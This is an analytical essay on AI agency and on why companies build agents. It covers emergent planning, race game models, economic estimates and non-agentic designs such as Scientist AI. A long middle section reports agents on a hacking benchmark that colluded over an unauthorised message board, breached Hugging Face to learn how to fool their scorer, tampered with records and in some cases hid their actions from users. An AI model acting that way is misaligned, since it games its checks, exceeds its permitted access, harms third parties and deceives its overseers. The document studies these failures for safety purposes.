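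According to Andreas, none of this makes the model as a whole an agent. The encyclopedia network doesn't have a coherent set of beliefs, since it writes as one author in one article and as another in the next. But it can act like any of these authors when it is in the right internal state, and Andreas expects such models to be building blocks for systems that communicate and act intentionally. This is a much more direct route to agency than a hidden search algorithm, because somebody only needs to prompt the model to continue as a determined hacker or a patient project manager, which the developer may not have intended.

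Language models also do some planning, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and internal features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

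This is a better example than the chess result of planning that nobody set out to build, because nobody trained the model specifically to plan couplets. But it is a very small example, since the plan covered one line and the request for a poem supplied the goal. The researchers got a satisfying account from their tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how much planning over longer spans it would miss. Current models do much of their longer planning in the reasoning they write out, which people can at least read.

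### Planners that recommend themselves, and users who build the loop

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool's best plan may be to put the tool in charge. A plan could do this without proposing it openly. It could be a complicated plan that puts the tool in charge as a side effect, or one that gets the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong thinks the argument gets stronger as the tool gets smarter, because a smarter tool is a more valuable resource.

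One commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, so if it is told to find a plan and stop, creating an agent that carries on would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that this instruction limits only the planning, and the plan itself may still be to build an agent. I think Armstrong is right, but only about open-ended requests. Another comment gave Google Maps as an example of a narrower request, since someone who asks it the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu.

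More seriously, part of the argument assumes its conclusion. Armstrong suggests that, depending on its preferences, the tool might mislead people to hide its goal of becoming an agent. But a system that misleads people to bring about a future it prefers is already an agent in every way that matters. The version of the argument in which the tool has no hidden motive avoids this problem.

Several commenters doubted that the line between tools and agents was clear enough for the argument to work. One asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agentic when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. Chatbots have developed in much this way, gaining web search, then the ability to run code, then permission to act on a user's files.

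Putting a plain model in a scaffold is the least speculative of the four routes, because people have already done it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that same month an outside developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that put the model in a loop and told it to pursue a goal. Auto-GPT worked badly, but the weak part was the model, which anybody could later replace with a better one. A company can look for people putting its model in a scaffold if it keeps the weights (the trained numbers) on its own computers, but it can't prevent them from doing so once it publishes the weights.

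### Aims that nobody chose

An agent can learn the wrong aim even when its developers reward the right behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes, where every door happens to be red. The agent is rewarded for reaching the door, but it would earn just as much by heading for anything red. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, where an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate competently to those objects instead of the door.

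Hubinger and colleagues call this an inner alignment failure, because the agent's objective differs from the one that training rewarded. An outer alignment failure is a mistake in the rewarded objective itself, such as a login software test that can pass while customers are still locked out. The most serious real example so far of aims that nobody chose has elements of both failures.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to the instructions, other methods would fail. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in about 30 to 40% of the target programs, the intended weakness can't be used to retrieve the flag.

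Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they turned a shared software service into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

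Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded, however, that the agents had already found a general way to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. They believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they attacked Hugging Face primarily to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their flags at the start and passed.

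Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board before the attack, and over 90% of them still joined it soon after, though a few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

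Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give useful information to the rest. This is hard to explain if each agent simply wanted the highest score for itself, but it is easier to understand given that the recruiting agents looked for volunteers that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Still, nobody at OpenAI had chosen to give the agents the aim of helping a collective that wasn't supposed to exist.

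OpenAI says that training encouraged the behaviours behind the incident. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced them. OpenAI also trains some agents to delegate work to each other, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

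That causal explanation comes from OpenAI alone, because METR had agreed not to investigate how training produced the behaviour. METR's account of the motive is independent but has limits. Three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that the analysis may have been too charitable to the agents.

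The incident doesn't show that the model had a secret long-term goal. The three investigators found that agents tampered with their records mainly to trick the scorer, and one of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and scaffold (the surrounding software) from the public version of ChatGPT. This is encouraging about ordinary use, but somebody who runs the same model in a different scaffold could bring the behaviour back.

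It was unique only in its scale. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents hid what they had done.

### The sceptical case

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) disputes the assumption that very capable AI must be a general agent. Drexler expects companies to build many services that each do a bounded task, and argues that together these could provide everything a general agent could. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that restricting the tasks used in training might make learned optimisers less likely. The Hugging Face incident is a problem for the more relaxed version of the argument, because every agent there had a bounded task and a limited budget, yet the bounds on the task did not limit the methods.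 Drexler could fairly answer that a broadly trained model is not the kind of narrow service he had in mind, but the leading companies are building broadly trained models.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives one point for each twitch. Shah therefore rejects the argument some people make that any sufficiently capable system must pursue goals because it must act as if it were maximising a utility function, or its choices would be inconsistent and others could exploit them. Hubinger and colleagues similarly observe that a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

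Shah is right that mathematics alone doesn't prove that capable systems will be dangerous agents. But neither the Sokoban result nor the commercial pressure to build agents deliberately depends on such a proof.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward is only a signal that changes the network during training, by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. The trained agent may therefore not want reward, although people often assume that it will. For example, an agent rewarded for fixing programs may have learned to fix programs without any interest in the reward.

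The Hugging Face agents, which spent days thinking about the scorer, don't necessarily contradict Turner, because he denies only that reward-seeking follows automatically. If training reinforced reasoning about how to pass tests, his account would predict more of it. But if the reward doesn't determine an agent's aim, developers can't learn that aim by looking at what they rewarded.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise the claim that training will probably produce a schemer, a system that behaves well only to avoid correction. The claim rests on the argument that many more possible goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it sincerely well behaved. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. Far more networks memorise the training examples and fail on new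 ones than learn the general pattern, yet training regularly finds networks that do learn it. Counting the possible networks doesn't measure which ones training tends to reach.

This is a good objection to any argument that relies on counting alone. Hubinger and colleagues mostly avoid it, because their conditions, such as simplicity and improvement in small steps, are guesses about what training tends to reach. The success of neural networks on new examples also doesn't show which aim an agent has learned. In the maze example, an agent that seeks red things will do perfectly in every new maze with red doors, just as an agent that seeks doors would.

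The sceptics have weakened the claim that dangerous agents are inevitable, and their arguments should lower confidence in any specific story about scheming. But they have not offered a way to show that a particular agent has the right aims. The proposal to refrain requires the builder to show this, so a person could agree with all four sceptics and still support the proposal.

### What a pledge about deliberate building would miss

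A pledge limited to agents built on purpose would probably have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI trained it to act with tools. But the pledge would need to apply during training. OpenAI says one of its teams saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, weeks before the attack. It also says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the communication was.

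A pledge not to build agents would miss a model that a company trained only to make predictions or answer questions but a customer then turned into an agent. It would also be easy to evade, since a company could call nearly any model a tool and let somebody else write the last few lines of code that make it an agent. A better pledge would depend on what the system can do in a good scaffold. The company would have to test each large model for this, whatever it had intended to build.

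Forbidding internal search instead would be a mistake. The rule would ban Leela's network, which looks ahead and is harmless, and it could miss a model that imitates a determined criminal without any search that researchers could identify. Nobody could enforce such a rule anyway. Jenner and colleagues needed thousands of puzzles with known solutions and a good guess about where to look before they could detect look-ahead of a couple of moves in a network with 109 million parameters. Frontier models are far larger and do far more than play chess, and no comparable inspection could yet certify that one doesn't plan.

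## What companies and researchers gain by building agents and lose by holding back

Companies build nearly all of today's agents on purpose, though agents may sometimes arise by accident. Customers pay for agents, and the companies' own researchers say they work faster using them. A company that held back alone would lose both the revenue and the speed, and its rivals would gain.

### Why finished work sells for more than advice

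Suppose the programmer with the broken login page costs her employer $100 an hour and would need two hours to fix it herself. A chatbot that halves the time saves $100. An agent that makes the repair and leaves her ten minutes of checking saves about $183. She can also run several agents at once but read only one chatbot's advice at a time, so a company that sells agents can sell far more computing to the same customer.

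Agents also suit more kinds of work. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, points out that older machine-learning models needed specialists and data for each task, and that chatbots still need frequent human help. He cites the example of an agent given $100,000 and told to set up a web store and earn $1 million.

OpenAI's own researchers, who are among the heaviest users of agents, seem to value them highly. In October, a researcher at the 90th percentile of use used $23,000 worth of agents a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This is rough evidence, because the trades were hypothetical and OpenAI sells the agents.

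### RAND's world of tools and world of agents

Tobias Sytsma of RAND, a policy research organisation, has estimated what a whole economy would gain. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two extremes between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can replace both, and eventually they can make more of themselves. His equations for output are, with the symbols slightly simplified:

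Tool World: Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α · (A·(L + ωN))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and each does the work of ω people. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is capital's share of output. L grows only as fast as the population, by less than 1% a year, while N grows with the stock of computing hardware, so investors can add workers by buying more hardware.

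Research works the same way in the model. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an economy needs ever more researchers to keep finding them at the same rate. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents work as researchers, and each counts as at least one human researcher.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities:

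| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a minority of simulations with explosive growth raises that average a lot. An economy that grew at the median Agent World rate for 20 years would be only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%. Tool World did better in 2% of the simulations.

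These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, as Sytsma acknowledges. Tool World lags because the model ties it to population growth. The most influential input is the number of agents that a unit of computing hardware can support, which he calls highly speculative and draws from a range whose top is a thousand times its bottom. The model also assumes that every agent is at least as productive as an average person and can substitute for one perfectly, that somebody has solved alignment, and that there are no rival countries. Growth barely improves in simulations where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and rises sharply where they exceed 90%.

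The cost of restraint is surprisingly low, given how much these assumptions favour agents. Sytsma calculates that Tool World's safety and other benefits would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the lost output through 2045. The lower figure applies to a planner who is very averse to risk. The proposal to refrain is more like a delay than a permanent Tool World, and he estimates that moving the date when agents can start to replicate by one year is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. A country could reasonably pay that as insurance against a catastrophe. A company has less reason to pay, because it would lose sales while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to other people.

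### What the companies earn

OpenAI and Anthropic already have large sales, though the public figures are uncertain. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Press reports in mid-August 2026 put it at just over $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that it was near $70 billion. Either OpenAI grew extraordinarily fast in six weeks or the reports counted different things. Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Annualised figures project a short recent period over a whole year, so they aren't comparable with a year's audited sales.

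Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. So far in 2026 it has grown at an annualized rate of eight times. OpenAI has been growing three or four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. Both companies sell chatbots as well as agents, and these figures don't separate the two, so it is unclear how much of the growth comes from agents.

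Revenue also pays for more computing power, as Todd notes, and more computing power helps produce the next model. A company that gave up agent sales would have less money to develop even its tools. Investors add to the pressure. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic planned in early November to go public later that month, in what could be the biggest initial share sale ever. A chief executive who wanted to stop selling agents after that would have to justify the decision to shareholders who had just invested in the company's growth.

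### What the customers get

Whether buyers get their money's worth is much less clear. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found a similar gap between use and results. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

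Bryan would expect a lag like this. A worker can try a chatbot without asking anybody, but a company that wants its agents to negotiate purchases has to change its contracts, its approval rules and some people's jobs. He compares agents to the petrol engine. In 1885 a farmer might have foreseen driving to market, but the important change was the tractor, which needed new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics. Thirty years later the farmer would still have missed many of the benefits. On this view, companies that use agents will profit from them, but only after a delay, and the companies that sell the agents will be paid sooner.

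Failed attempts are another reason for doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's success rate might have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If an agent succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, it would succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Suppose each attempt costs $10 for every hour that a person would need, a person costs $100 an hour, and somebody can recognise a success for free. The last column uses the kind of curve that METR fits to its results, with an illustrative slope of b = 1:

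| Length of task | Cost of a person | Agent's cost per success, with a half-life | Agent's cost per success, with METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $200 | $40 | $40 |
| 8 hours | $800 | $1,280 | $400 |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $40,960 | $1,440 |

The two curves give similar success rates for two-hour tasks but very different ones for 16-hour tasks. OpenAI's figures fit the gentler curve better. Its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and still managed 35% of tasks twice as long. If success followed a half-life, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it to about 21%. Success also depended on the kind of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of those writing code for the software that serves finished models.

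Costs limit what agents can profitably do today, but that doesn't give companies much reason to stop developing them. A better agent can do longer tasks profitably, and the first company to build one can sell work that no other company can.

### Agents that speed up the company's own research

AI companies also use their own agents, and they face fewer of Bryan's obstacles because they can reorganise their research around agents as soon as the agents work. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from standard economic models that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a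 researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That condition is very uncertain, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

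METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before rests on benchmark scores as well as surveys. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for the underlying acceleration were 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

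Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR deserves some trust here because it doesn't accept payment from the companies for its work, though it does accept free model access from them.

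Anthropic's own statements through September stopped short of a sustained doubling. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and according to Mowshowitz the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. Then on 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces these changes through the company's filings. (A bot shares the byline, but the article quotes the documents directly.)

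The statements conflict less than they seem to:

- METR had later data and included models that Anthropic hadn't released. This is why its figure of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.
- Anthropic's policy asks for more than a high number. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.
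- The policy also allows the company to count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. Anthropic based its November decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, and a system card from the day before still said that its newest released model didn't appear to meet the threshold.

The August figure was close to the threshold in any case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". If METR is right that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is a large advantage but not yet a sustained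 doubling.

The difference between a 1.7-fold and a twofold speedup hardly matters to a company deciding whether to hold back. If agents double the pace of research, a company that gives them up for a year makes one year of progress while its rival makes two. The rival then has better agents for the following year. Because the proposal to refrain covers research as well as products, a company that followed it would give up its best means of catching up.

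### What researchers gain

Individual researchers have their own reasons to build agents, though the evidence for these is patchy. The best supported is that people like working with them. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast, but METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these numbers.

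The benefits to a researcher may not last. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people. They reported getting more done and succeeding at tasks outside their expertise, but some worried about losing their skills. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one employee who felt like they were coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". Engineers still have some incentive to continue, because one who stops gives up the benefits now while the company goes on automating the job.

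Benchmarks also give researchers a reason to work on agents, because a striking result on METR's time horizon or ARC-AGI-3 requires it. Such results plausibly help researchers get papers into conferences, get hired and negotiate higher pay, but this claim rests mostly on argument. There seems to be no public comparison of pay or publication rates between people who work on agents and people who work on tools. Anthropic gave METR data that attributed progress to particular staff, so the company could reward people for making models more capable, but the data don't show that it does.

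Researchers may care more about working at the frontier than about pay. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A researcher who left for a university would lose access to them, along with most of the computing power needed to study them. Even someone who thinks the company is moving too fast may stay in the hope of making the models safer.

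These incentives can change, however, and researchers evidently do move to other work when a company makes room for it. OpenAI says that its documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, as new people arrived and existing researchers moved over. This was the largest absolute increase in any of the company's major research areas, and growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident.

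### A race between two companies

A small game shows how these incentives combine. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to build agents or hold back. If anyone builds, there is a chance p of a disaster that would cost each company L, so each bears an expected loss of pL. A's payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 1 − pL |
| A builds | 4 − pL | 2 − pL |

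B's payoffs mirror A's. If B builds, A should build too, because 2 − pL is always larger than 1 − pL. The danger exists either way, so A may as well have the revenue. If B holds back, A should build only if pL is less than 1, because only then is 4 − pL larger than 3.

When pL is below 1, each company does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 2 − pL, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't change this, because a company certain its rival would hold back would still gain by building.

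When pL is above 1, a company that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual building, and the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, building is worth 2 + 2q − pL on average, and holding back is worth 1 + 2q − pL + q·pL. Holding back is better when

q > 1 / (pL)

A needs to be more than 80% sure of B when pL = 1.25, but only 20% sure when pL = 5. Companies that take the danger more seriously therefore need less trust in each other, so evidence of danger can make restraint easier even if they learn nothing about each other from it.

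The game leaves out at least two important things. First, it assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If a second builder raises the chance of disaster enough to increase A's expected loss by more than 1, A should hold back even when B builds, and "they will do it anyway" is no longer a good excuse. Second, L counts only the company's loss, not the world's. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so pL could easily be below 1 for its shareholders when it is far above 1 for everybody else. Its managers and staff might judge the risk differently, since they would live through the disaster too.

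*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines how carefully companies build when they are already racing. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the world then avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The quantity e, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses

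s = μ / (n·e)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the danger disappears.

Surprisingly, teams knowing more about each other can increase the risk. If the two teams with e = 1 can see each other's capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, since any more would let the other team overtake it. The average lead is a third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. This is a reason to be careful about publishing who is ahead, but not about publishing whether a system is safe. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that no team can decline to race, so it probably overstates the pressure on companies that can share a market.

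### Which game the companies describe

The leading companies mostly talk as if pL were above 1 and they didn't trust each other. In its safety policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them alone. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower pace, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to the Indian Express. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, which would make sense if they think the danger is small or the loss from falling behind is large, especially with China also competing.

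Calls for a joint slowdown are weak evidence that a company isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company in one would say the same. In both versions of the game, a company would rather have everybody hold back than have everybody build, and it risks little by saying so. Anthropic's acceleration doesn't settle the matter either, because its rivals were still building agents, and in both versions a company does best to build when its rivals are building.

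Anthropic's redactions show how little trust there is between rivals. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A company that expected its rivals to slow down would have less reason to worry about helping them, though it would still have trade secrets to protect.

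The companies may also be moving from one game to the other. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its July models to be low, and METR agreed, so pL may have been below 1 for those models. In its November filing, Anthropic warns that as Claude speeds up the company's work, people may find some processes difficult to understand and control. If p rises with capability, mutual restraint could become stable just as the money at stake grows and companies become more tempted to break their promises.

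A penalty of more than 1 for building, in fines or lost business, would make holding back a company's best choice in either game, whatever its rival did and however small it thought the danger was. Companies can't easily impose such a penalty on each other, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to, so it would probably have to come from a government.

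## Non-agentic systems as a substitute, and what they give up

How much is lost by forgoing agents depends on what people can use instead. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a system that completes tasks on its own, but researchers have designed non-agentic systems that could do much more. The most detailed design is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern deep learning, is trying to build it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025.

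### Oracles and services

The oldest design is the oracle, a system allowed only to answer questions. Early proposals assumed that an oracle might have goals and tried to stop it from pursuing them through its answers. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke describe two ways to do this. One oracle may only pick from a short list, such as 1,000 molecules that a laboratory could test. Each answer then carries about ten bits of information, which leaves little room to manipulate anyone. The other oracle answers in full, but a machine hides some of its answers from everyone at random, and only the hidden answers earn a reward. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers. This works only if an answer can be checked without anyone reading it, which is easy for a prediction of tomorrow's share price but infeasible for the design of a new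 cancer treatment.

Drexler proposed a collection of services that each receive a task, a budget and a deadline, return a result and stop. To develop a translation program, one service might collect text, a second might propose network designs, a third might train the networks and a fourth might look for errors, while people decide what to build and whether to release it. A company could keep improving its AI this way without building any system that improves itself.

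The weak point in Drexler's design is the choice of which service to call next. Having people choose slows the work down, but if software chooses in pursuit of a goal, the whole collection is an agent. Drexler accepts that dangerous agents could emerge fairly easily in a world full of such services, so his design is a safer way to get the benefits of AI but wouldn't keep agents from appearing.

### How Scientist AI answers a question

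In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system with no goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, an ability to act and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would act only by giving answers and have no preferences among outcomes.

It has two parts. The world model proposes theories, which are sets of cause-and-effect statements in words or formal language. It gives each theory T a weight that depends on how well T explains the data D and how short it is:

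P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−length of T in bits)

The inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D)

Suppose two theories explain the data on a new drug equally well. One implies a 30% chance of liver damage and the other implies none, so the system should answer 15%. Because both theories fit the data, a system trained in the ordinary way could settle on the second and report no danger.

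There are far too many theories to add up, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the sum. The world model would generate imaginary cases for the network to practise on, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have tried these methods only on small theories in narrow fields, and nobody has shown that the methods scale to frontier models.

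The system also learns to explain what people write, whereas a language model learns to imitate it. If a forum post claims that a herb cures cancer, the data records only that somebody wrote this. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, and its truth is one possible explanation for the post. Because the system doesn't learn by imitation, it should not pick up writers' goals the way a language model does.

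In a newer version of the design, the Explainer component proposes intermediate statements. The system estimates how likely each statement is, and how likely the answer is if that statement is true. The average should equal the probability it gives the answer directly, and training penalises any mismatch. Existing language models often lack this consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that the models' probability estimates break simple rules, such as that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%.

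### Why goals shouldn't form, and how far the argument goes

The 2025 paper gives several reasons to expect that Scientist AI would stay free of goals:

- Its training objective depends on a fixed set of data. A reinforcement learner can earn more by changing its surroundings, but Scientist AI can improve its score only by changing its own parameters.
- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the preference for short theories. A system that shaded an answer to influence somebody would score worse. The exception is a question with an impossible premise, where any answer is equally valid, so the system should refuse those.
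- It starts afresh with every question and has no memory in which to keep a plan.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely at the outset, and any computation spent on scheming is unavailable for prediction.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with today's assistants, whose developers train them to please users and so, in effect, to care about the consequences of their answers.

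The argument from a single correct answer holds fully only for a perfectly trained network, and no real network is perfect. A slightly inaccurate one could be inaccurate in a harmful pattern. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to close this gap. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that fraction. Then

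chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

To take invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect the multiplier to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, a property they call consequence invariance. They expect the fraction of dangerous predictors to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

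The proof's result depends almost entirely on C and R, which nobody can calculate in practice. The figure of 10^−20,000 is only an illustration, as Bengio and colleagues say, but it makes the danger look much smaller than it may be. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause, so a predictor that had learned to underrate one kind of emotional harm could get thousands of those turns wrong together.

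They also admit that a hidden optimiser could form in the network and hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations. They reply that it would still have to make coordinated errors to do harm, and training penalises errors. They propose to test the theory by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

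### What LawZero has produced

LawZero began with about $30 million and over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. At list prices, that sum would pay for the current agent use of about 50 median OpenAI researchers for one working year. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

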